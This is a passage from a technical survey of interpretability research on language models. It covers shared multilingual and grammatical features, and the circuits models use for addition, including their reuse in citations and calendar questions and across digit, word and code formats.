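Harrasse and colleagues switched the output language using a few late features that are active on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. In the graphs, these features receive information about the language from early features and directly from the tokens. The researchers set one language's late features to zero and added another's, using activity levels from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language then rose substantially in the model's ranking, but to bring it to the top, they usually had to change further features or search for the right intervention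 strength. The late features therefore have a large influence on the output language but don't determine the right word by themselves.

These experiments also suggest why models do worse in some languages even though the middle layers are shared. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the late layers, where the model produces words in a particular language. Arabic had an additional problem because the tokenizer often split its words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to put back together.

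### Grammar

Grammar is a harder test of whether features are shared across languages than famous bridges or seasons, because languages mark gender, number and tense very differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for common grammatical features in 23 languages. They studied the middle layer of both Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

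Researchers trained a probe for each language and grammatical concept. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a sentence contains a plural. They then estimated which autoencoder features most influenced each probe's prediction and kept the top 32. For the same concept in different languages, up to half of these features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The amount of sharing was similar in Llama and Aya, so a model doesn't seem to need training data balanced across languages to develop shared features.

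Some of this overlap could come from features that matter for grammar in general. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the multilingual features for different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural, and found an average overlap of about 14%. The overlap between singular and masculine was 41%, which is unsurprising, since many languages mark both on the same word.

Removing all the features that were influential in at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a fairly small set of widely shared features.

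A probe only shows that information is present in the model. To find out whether the model uses it, Brinkmann and colleagues changed one shared feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned present tense into past or singular into plural, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. For some concepts, a single feature was not enough. The researchers had to tune each feature's strength for the concept and language, often to levels well above normal, and some interventions produced nonsense. Features with a large effect on a probe also didn't always have a similar effect on the model's output.

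Languages can also share features for style. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) identifies a common set of features for informal language. The decoder vectors of these features point in more similar directions than those of randomly chosen features, so they seem to form a related group.

### Features for a single language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples in one language, and its activity rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. Of about two million features, 540 (roughly 0.03%) qualified across 15 languages.

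The search finds features that track a language as a whole, and a model may need only a few dozen of those for each language. The remaining 99.97% may still include language-specific features. For example, the search would miss a feature that responds to one uncommon French word, because that feature could never be active on 10% of French tokens.

The 540 features affected the model's language. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the features for one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others. When they boosted the features without giving the model a prompt, it could start writing in that language. Counting which features were active also identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

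Most of the language-specific features were in the middle and late layers, as were features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Other studies found early layers to be language-specific, and the 10% requirement is again the likely reason for the difference. Harrasse and colleagues found that early language-specific features often respond to a particular token, and few individual tokens are common enough to meet that requirement.

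A feature can also be shared among some languages and unreliable in others. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatically written labels described a meaning. These features failed to activate up to four times as often on Serbian versions of the sentences as on English rewordings. This comparison somewhat favours English, because English was used to select the features. Neither Serbian script was used in the selection, but the features failed to activate up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters, although the words were identical.

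The gap grew in later layers, and the labels did not indicate it. Most work on shared features uses widely spoken languages such as English, French and Chinese, so a feature that looks language-independent in those languages may be much less reliable in a language with little training data.

### Do models think in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, 2025) argue that models select the main words of a sentence in a representation space centred on English. They had four open models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most multilingual training. The figures for the European languages are harder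 to interpret because some words, like Dutch "water", are spelled the same in English. The English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it seldom appeared for words such as prepositions and determiners.

Schut and colleagues also used steering vectors, which they added to a model's internal activity to push its writing towards a topic such as animals. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. They argue that the source language would make little difference if the models' concepts were language-neutral.

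Another possible explanation is that a model trained mostly on English represents English sentences more clearly, so an English vector captures a shared concept with less noise. Some of the paper's other results point toward this explanation. Vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages. Schut and colleagues could also blend a model's internal states for the same fact in two languages with little loss of accuracy, and this mainly changed the language of the answer. That would be hard to explain if the model could not separate the fact from the language.

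The logit lens adds a further complication because it can only give its results in words. Even when a concept belongs to no language, it shows the closest words. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same internal states in up to 12 models. The logit lens indicated much more English than a method that compared each state with the model's typical activity for each language. The two methods often identified different dominant languages, including throughout training in the two models for which earlier versions were available.

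Neither method is neutral. The second learns what each language looks like from the model's activity on text in that language, which could bias it towards the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method is more accurate, since nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly. Their results still make it hard to accept logit lens percentages as a measure of how much a model thinks in English.

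When a model writes out its reasoning, its use of English is easier to test. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that translate tasks into English, plan in English and then answer. Removing the translation tool made behavior less consistent across languages, at least in the three of four models that relied on it heavily. When told to reason in the task's language, the agents complied less than 1% of the time. But these results concern the text that models write, and a model could write in English while representing concepts in a form common to all languages.

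Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate position on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which its concepts are multilingual but English is the default output. In the antonym graphs, the shared "say large" features have stronger links to English words, while French and Chinese words depend more on additional features for saying "large" in that language. The English quotation-mark features have little direct effect on the English word and mainly inhibit other features that would suppress it. One of those other features promotes "large" in Romance languages and suppresses it elsewhere, especially in English.

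Harrasse and colleagues found something similar in their own models and in Llama. The dominant language had fewer of the late, constantly active features than the others, as one would expect if producing it takes less of a signal. This view is also consistent with most of the evidence from Wendler and colleagues and from Schut and colleagues. If shared concepts have stronger connections to English words, the logit lens will show English in the middle layers even when the model is not translating.

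Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the idea of an English default by intervention. They looked for passages that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a successful prompt about a different passage. Any effect that both versions produced could not come from the passage's content.

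When the successful prompt asked for English, copying at layers 15 and 16 switched most outputs to English. The unrelated passage worked just as well as the matching one, because the rest of the failing prompt still supplied the content. The matching passage had an advantage only from layer 17 onward. On multiple-choice questions about a text, copying from the matching prompt gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from an unrelated prompt stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Other specific languages became transferable much later, at around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

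At the last token, the signal for English appears before the content and doesn't depend on it. The signal is more like a default setting that later layers can override, which doesn't fit the idea that the model works out an answer in English words and then translates it. However, the experiment covers only this position, and the content may already be present at earlier tokens.

The result also suggests that feature-based methods may miss some language-specific computation. The early switch to English behaved like a single direction in the model's activity, but no set of autoencoder features that Qian and Scherrer tried could reproduce it. The later distinction between related languages had clear features, but interventions at the last token did not change the output language. Qian and Scherrer used autoencoders rather than transcoders, so these findings may not apply to attribution graphs.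 If they do, part of the English default would be hidden in the error nodes, and the graphs would make the computation look more neutral between languages than it is.

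## Addition features that are reused outside arithmetic problems

The shared features described so far represent the same concept in several languages. A model might also reuse a step of a calculation, even in texts that don't look like arithmetic. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run a model on every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and also found one of its addition features active in astronomical tables, accounts and journal citations.

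### Two paths to 95

Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Its graph begins with features that represent each number's exact value, last digit and rough size. Attention carries this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens along separate paths.

One path computes the last digit of the sum. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9, "add _9", feeds into "_6 + _9", which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That feature promotes "sum = _5", a feature for sums that end in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds into "~36 + ~60", which is active when one number is near 36 and the other near 60, and this promotes a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

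Neither the last digit nor the size estimate is enough by itself, but 95 is the only number that ends in 5 and lies within five of 92. Both paths feed into a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer. This method doesn't require carrying the 1, because the size estimate settles the tens digit. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the short prompt.

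### Plotting every two-digit sum

To find out what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues recorded its activity at the "=" token for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted the results on a grid with one number on each axis, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had done for neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024).

| Pattern on the grid | What the feature responds to | Example |
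|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical lines | One of the two numbers | "add _9" |
| Separate points | A particular combination of the two | "_6 + _9" |
| Diagonal lines | The sum | "sum = _5" |
| Lines or points that repeat every ten | Last digits only | All three examples above |
| Smeared lines or points | Approximate values | "~36 + ~60" |

The plot shows every problem in this set on which a feature is active. Ordinary text is easier to misread. Ameisen and colleagues had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature when they looked only at text, because a number ending in 5 tends to follow text that activates either one. The plot makes the difference obvious, because a "sum = _5" feature is also active on 7+8 and 1+4.

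The plots also make the connections between features interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues took the 2,931 features in their 18-layer research model that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems and examined the virtual weights between them, which are the same on every prompt. These weights form a more general version of the graph for 36+59. Features for adding a particular number connect to features for combinations, which connect to features for sums. For example, a feature for saying a number that ends in 5 receives input from features for 6+9 and for 7+8. The connections are therefore shared across problems, although virtual weights leave out the information that attention carries from the two numbers to the "=" token.

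### Why a combination has to come before the sum

Ameisen and colleagues call features like "_6 + _9" lookup table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs them because a feature that applies a threshold to an additive input can't use the simpler method of detecting sums ending in 5 directly.

Suppose that a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second:

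$$h(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$$

The feature is active when $h$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Whatever $f$ and $g$ are, the same four terms appear on both sides of this equation:

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is greater than $2\theta$. The right side must be too, so at least one of its terms exceeds $\theta$. The feature must then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6, not 5.

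A single additive step with a threshold can detect one combination of digits. If a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 each contribute 1, everything else contributes 0, and the threshold is 1.5, only that pair exceeds it. A later feature can then collect the outputs of all the lookup features whose sums end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "_6 + _9" feature as responding to the two digits in either order. A single additive step that did this would also respond to at least one of 6+6 and 9+9. So either the feature does respond to at least one of those pairs, or an earlier layer has already done part of the computation.

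Ameisen and colleagues attribute lookup features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder. Some models, however, aren't limited to additive inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP neuron multiplies two values computed separately from the residual stream. A transcoder for such a model would still have to approximate those neurons with features that threshold a sum, so it might contain lookup features where the model has none.

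### Suppressing one digit

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group of features to the negative of its usual activity. Suppressing the "_6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The tens digit fits the size estimate, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself.

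By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give 92, because 6+6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 98. Reversing a feature's activity differs from removing a digit, and it may put later layers into a state that no real sum produces.

The separation between the paths is better supported than any explanation of the exact wrong answers. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the model still had a rough estimate but had lost the last digit.

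### Tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues noticed the wider use of the "_6 + _9" feature when they read texts on which it was active. Many were not arithmetic problems, but the context often implied that the next number would end in 5 because it was the sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

One text was a table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. The earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so minute 45 was a plausible end time. The feature was most active where the model had to predict that number. Another text was a table of monthly costs that rose from $17,940 to $26,880 and then to $35,820. The last increase was $8,940, although Lindsey and colleagues give it as $8,970. Either figure is about 9 thousand, and 26 plus 9 is 35.

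One example is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, in which the model has to complete the year after the digit "1". If a journal founded in 1960 publishes one volume a year, the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For volume 36, that is 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the last digits being added are again 6 and 9.

The graph contains five features also seen in plain sums: "add ~36", "add _6", "_6 + _9", "~36 + ~60" and "sum = _95". It also contains two groups of journal features, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0. The two paths from 36+59 are recognisable here, with the journal's founding year in place of the second number.

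The feature is active on both prompts and leads to the same "sum = _95" feature in each, but its inputs are only partly the same. In the plain sum, the 9 is written in the prompt. The citation has no 9 before the year, so the model has to get it from what it has learned about the journal. The feature seems to represent adding 6 and 9 regardless of where the digits come from.

Without any intervention, the model gave "995" a probability of 98.6%. When Lindsey and colleagues set the lookup feature to −2 times its usual activity, "997" became the most likely completion at 54.8%, followed by "993" at 22.2%. Most of this effect was indirect, through the features for sums and for particular outputs. The researchers then suppressed "_6 + _9" and inserted a feature for "_9 + _9" at its natural strength. This made 1998 the most likely year, at 66.6%, and reduced 1995 to 18.2%.

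The inserted feature changed the last digit of the year to 8, the last digit of 9+9, and the model still placed the year in the 1990s. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model has memorised the year of this volume and the addition features are active but irrelevant. The inserted feature also had this effect without exaggerated activity, unlike the synonym features in the antonym experiment.

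It is less certain how widely the feature is reused. Lindsey and colleagues found the examples by inspection and traced one of them in detail. They did not measure how often the feature is active in texts where adding 6 and 9 would make no sense, so we can't tell from the examples how closely its use elsewhere matches its role in sums.

### When the sum is not the answer

The model should output the result of an addition when it completes a plain sum or a citation, but in a longer calculation it has to keep the result for another step. Lindsey and colleagues examined the second case with the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27.

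The graph contains a lookup feature for 4+5. By default this feature promotes "9" as the next token, which would be the wrong answer here, but it also supplies 9 to the part of the circuit that multiplies by 3, and so contributes to the correct answer, 27. Other features represent the type of expression, including that a multiplication remains, and they make the model more likely to multiply instead of answering 9 immediately.

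If the graph is right, a lookup feature can represent the same sum, such as 4+5, in different contexts, while other features help determine how the model uses it. A reusable part of a calculation would have to work this way, but Lindsey and colleagues present the graph only as suggestive of a general strategy. An experiment like the one on the citation would be stronger evidence. If replacing the feature for 4+5 with one for 4+4 gave 24, the multiplication step would evidently be using the sum, whereas a feature that merely promoted its own total would give 8.

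### Many rules or one algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic without transcoders and argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules rather than a single procedure. They tested four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's success.

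Many of these neurons responded to a pattern a person can describe. One was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it promoted numbers in that range. For 226−68, it raised the score of 158 along with those of many wrong answers, while other neurons promoted different sets of numbers that also included 158. The correct answer received the most combined support, so no single neuron had to identify it. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, although the researchers had chosen the types of rule themselves.

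To test this, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell more on problems to which the rule applied than on others, but the average fall was only 29 percentage points from a starting level of 95%, partly because several other rules also supported each answer. When they instead removed 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a given problem, accuracy dropped almost to zero. The model made errors on problems where the neurons gave the correct answer less total support, not because it lacked applicable rules.

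Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more like an algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

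$C$ is a matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream. The circle with period 10 turns once every ten numbers, so it represents the last digit. Each number is 36 degrees past the previous one, which puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. The circle with period 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, and the circle with period 100 gives the position within a hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this way of adding the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small transformers.

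In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description by replacing the model's internal state with the state that the formula predicts. At some layers, the nine-value formula for the sum preserved the answer better than a general 27-dimensional statistical summary. The formula fit some other tasks, such as integer division, less well.

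The step that turns two positions into their sum is still missing from this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but they could not isolate this computation. They also found that the representation of the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models, and suggest that Llama's multiplying neurons may be the reason.

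The two accounts may largely describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 seems to follow a simple rule, but it could also be one of several neurons that together represent a position on the circle with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as compatible with both accounts. The last-digit and size paths resemble precise and rough versions of the circles. The lookup features show how simple rules feed into more complex ones, which turns the "bag of heuristics" into a "graph of heuristics". But some of their features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit the circles.

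### Months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives better evidence that the accounts are compatible and that models reuse addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of 12, which might suggest that it would move six places around the circle.

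Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state between prompts. They located the directions in the residual stream that carry the result of each task, then copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", whatever the question was. The method gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it did about as well as the model normally does.

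Copying also worked in the opposite direction. When the state from "six months after August" was copied into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, the copied state produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they led to different numbers, so the model had not converted the total to a month by this stage.

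The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, were important across the tasks. Without them, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues removed all the layer's other MLP neurons instead, accuracy was 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group jointly represent the sum on one circle. Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even sums, and removing only those two shifted probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, much as suppressing "_6 + _9" made Haiku's answer less precise.

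On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, more than half of the 28 neurons multiply a reading that depends on the starting point by one that depends on the amount to add. The additive argument rules out this kind of multiplication for lookup features. It gives Llama a way to form the products that the trigonometric identity requires, but doesn't prove that Llama uses the identity.

This study is more systematic evidence of reuse than the citation example because it covers many combinations of inputs, tests transfer in both directions, and doesn't depend on a transcoder. However, it is limited to one model and to questions about moving forward in time. Steering the model along the circles alone also required ten times the usual strength. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, but answering the questions also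 requires a conversion step that is less reliable. Llama answered only 82% of the month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, and most errors on the three tasks occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle. Even on month questions that the model got wrong, the copied state gave the right total in 63% of interventions, which shows that the model had often added correctly and then failed to find the month.

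### Recognising that a sum is needed

None of this explains how a model recognises that it should add. In the citation, Haiku has to identify 36 as the volume and 837 as the page, retrieve the year *Polymer* began, and combine that year with the volume number. The graph is computed with attention patterns frozen, so it can't show why the model uses 36 rather than 837 in the sum. Lindsey and colleagues leave this question open for all their examples.

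In a plain sum, the plus sign is an explicit cue to add. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation, so the sign must affect which neurons the model uses. In the questions about months, the cue is the word "after". A citation or a table of measurements has no comparable cue, so the model must infer the operation from the format and earlier entries.

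*Assign and Add* (2026) may help explain how a model chooses which numbers to add. It studies a small transformer trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as on a clock. Some prompts contain the numbers themselves, and others contain variables that stand for them. Attention retrieves the numbers, and the second layer's MLP block adds them. Just before that block, the model's internal state is similar for prompts with the same underlying sum, whether or not they use variables. A larger model could likewise use one addition mechanism for numbers it finds in many different ways. But addition was always the right operation in the small model's task, so the model never had to infer from a list of references that a year should be calculated by adding.

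## Whether arithmetic circuits carry over from digits to words and code

Language models often solve "44 + 22" but fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two", although a model that reuses its addition steps in citations and calendar questions should also reuse them when a sum is written in words. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models use the same parts for both formats, with far more problems than the case studies above. They worked directly on neurons and connections in the original models, which avoids the approximation errors of a transcoder but gives up its more readable features.

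### Attribution patching

All three studies begin with pairs of prompts that have different answers, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". In activation patching, researchers run the model on the second prompt, overwrite one unit's activity with its value from the first, and measure how far the model's preference moves towards the first prompt's answer. This measures the unit's effect directly, but each unit needs its own run, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, has about 1.8 million MLP neurons.

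Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. With $x$ for the original prompt and $x'$ for the altered one, the score of unit $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\right|_{x'}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activity and $M$ measures how strongly the model's output favors the first answer. The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which $M$ changes for small changes in $a_i$. *AtP* (2024) explains that the method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients, regardless of the number of units.

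A unit scores highly only if it changes between the prompts and that change affects the answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key", but only some affect the choice between "are" and "is".

The estimate treats the model's response as a straight line. If patching changes a unit's activity by $\delta$, the true effect is

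$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = M'(a)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the way later layers respond to the change, so it can't be corrected by looking at the patched unit alone. The error can be large. In a test on connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large. A few components may cause most of the trouble: in GPT-2, four of them accounted for 80% of the test error in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). The rankings therefore need to be checked by direct intervention, which all three arithmetic studies did in some form.

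### Digits and three languages

De Varda and colleagues tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their 2,000 problems were additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, each written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They made each altered prompt by turning every plus into a minus and vice versa.

Attribution patching usually measures a preference for the correct answer. If a model mostly gets Italian sums wrong, this finds the units that would have produced the right answer, not the ones the model used. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers, $\hat{y}$ to the original prompt and $\hat{y}'$ to the altered one:

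$$m(z) = \log P(\hat{y}\mid z) - \log P(\hat{y}'\mid z), \qquad M(z) = \frac{m(z)-m(x')}{m(x)-m(x')}$$

$M$ equals 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, so scores from different problems are on the same scale. The researchers averaged the scores of the MLP units at the last token of the prompt and defined each format's circuit as the top 1% of units.

If two circuits of equal size have a share $s$ of their units in common, their Jaccard overlap is $J = s/(2-s)$. Solving for the share gives

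$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Approximate share of units in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Even the Italian figure is far above the 0.005 expected by chance, but it is less impressive compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks. Using the same method and cutoff, Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.047 between tasks from different domains, such as grammar and physical reasoning. The comparison is rough because their models were larger and had been tuned to follow instructions.

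Accuracy and overlap both fell from English to Spanish to Italian, but three formats are too few to establish a relationship. Differences between models are better evidence. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

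Since most of the models' Italian answers were wrong, the Italian circuit mainly reflects how they produce wrong answers, and its low overlap doesn't show that they use different units when they get an Italian sum right. De Varda and colleagues removed this difference in accuracy in a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,600 correctly solved and 400 incorrectly solved problems in each format. A circuit found in any format then helped predict which problems the model solved in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53, as expected if all four formats draw on a common circuit to different degrees.

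### Predicting single answers

De Varda and colleagues also asked whether a model uses its digit circuit more on the word problems it gets right. For each problem, they added up the attribution scores of the units in the digit circuit, a total they call the loading. Correct answers had a higher average loading than wrong ones for every model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

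Accuracy was close to zero when loading on the digit circuit was low. When loading was high, the model was more likely to be right, but the outcome was harder to predict. Low use of the circuit therefore predicts failure better than high use predicts success. One plausible reason is that, besides calculating, the model must read the number words correctly and express the result.

To check that this wasn't an artefact of the approximation, the researchers ran the intervention directly. While the model read the altered prompt, they set the digit circuit's units to their activity on the original prompt and measured how much of the original preference returned. More of it tended to return on problems the model had solved correctly. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 model-language combinations, significant in 32, and much stronger than for random units.

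In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit based only on correctly solved digit problems predicted accuracy on problems written in words as well as a circuit based on all the digit problems did. A circuit based on incorrectly solved problems had almost no predictive value, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. However, it came from only 400 problems, so it may have been noisier.

The loading is less useful in practice for predicting whether the model will answer correctly. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a simple measure of its uncertainty, explained about as much of the variation in correctness in English (11.9%, against 11.0% for the loading) and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). The loading still added information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as two probes trained to predict correctness on digit problems.

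### Symbols, word problems and Python

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) searched for circuits only on problems the model had solved, to separate the effect of format from the effect of wrong answers. They studied Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, written as symbols, Python code or word problems. They used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then ranked them by activation patching, so the final order reflects measured effects.

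The overlap between all three formats was highest when about 50 to 100 neurons were kept per layer, and it gradually declined as lower-ranked neurons were added. If the neurons were selected at random, the overlap would rise as more were added. The decline suggests that the three formats share the most important neurons, and that the next most important are more specific to one format.

Naganna and colleagues then tested the neurons common to all three circuits:

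- **Sufficiency.** They replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with their average activity. For addition and subtraction, performance approached that of the intact model at a circuit size of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually.
- **Necessity.** They replaced only the shared neurons with their averages. Performance fell rapidly, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

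These tests measure performance by comparing the score of the correct number with the highest score of any token, so a model can do well even if it scores a wrong answer slightly higher than the correct one. The tests also left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so they show only that the late MLP layers use shared neurons once the rest of the model has supplied the numbers and the operation. The earlier steps may well differ. Naganna and colleagues cite work by Mamidanna and colleagues in which a small set of attention connections carried the numbers to the last token in plain sums but did not work for word problems or code.

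One experiment tried to correct wrong answers. The researchers found problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, then copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Their main results are for problems that the model failed when they were written in symbols. Symbols were not always the easiest format. For example, Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplication problems in code, 75% in symbols and 65% as word problems.

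Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activity came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when the activity came from code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The experiment shows that later parts of the model can use these neurons' activity in the same way in either format. But the copied activity came from a run with the same numbers and the correct answer. In Llama-3-8B, a simple probe could usually read the answer from the residual stream at layer 19 in every format, and most of the copied layers come later. The intervention may therefore supply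 a finished answer instead of restarting a failed calculation. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for example if the model misread the problem or didn't move the right numbers to the last token.

### Arithmetic, spelling and grammar

If a model uses the same circuit for digits and words, it might also use that circuit for almost any text. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* tests this on five models with ten tasks. Three of the tasks require calculation: sums in digits, sums in number words, and longer word problems. Two others use the same expressions as the sums but only require the model to convert them from digits to words or back. If circuits depended mainly on the input, these conversion tasks should have the same circuits as the sums.

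Two more tasks compare the structure of expressions and sentences. In one, the model has to name the part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it has to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". The remaining tasks test subject–verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and category names, such as "flowers" for roses.

These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The researchers found them with a version of attribution patching from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the problem this helps with, which is that a gradient near zero at one prompt can hide an important component. They kept the top 2.5% of connections for each task.

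To test one task's circuit on another task, they left its connections alone and replaced the activity on every other connection with activity from the second task's altered prompt. Only the list of connections came from the first task. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than on the altered prompt, and 1 means that it matched the intact model. The scores for Qwen3-8B include these:

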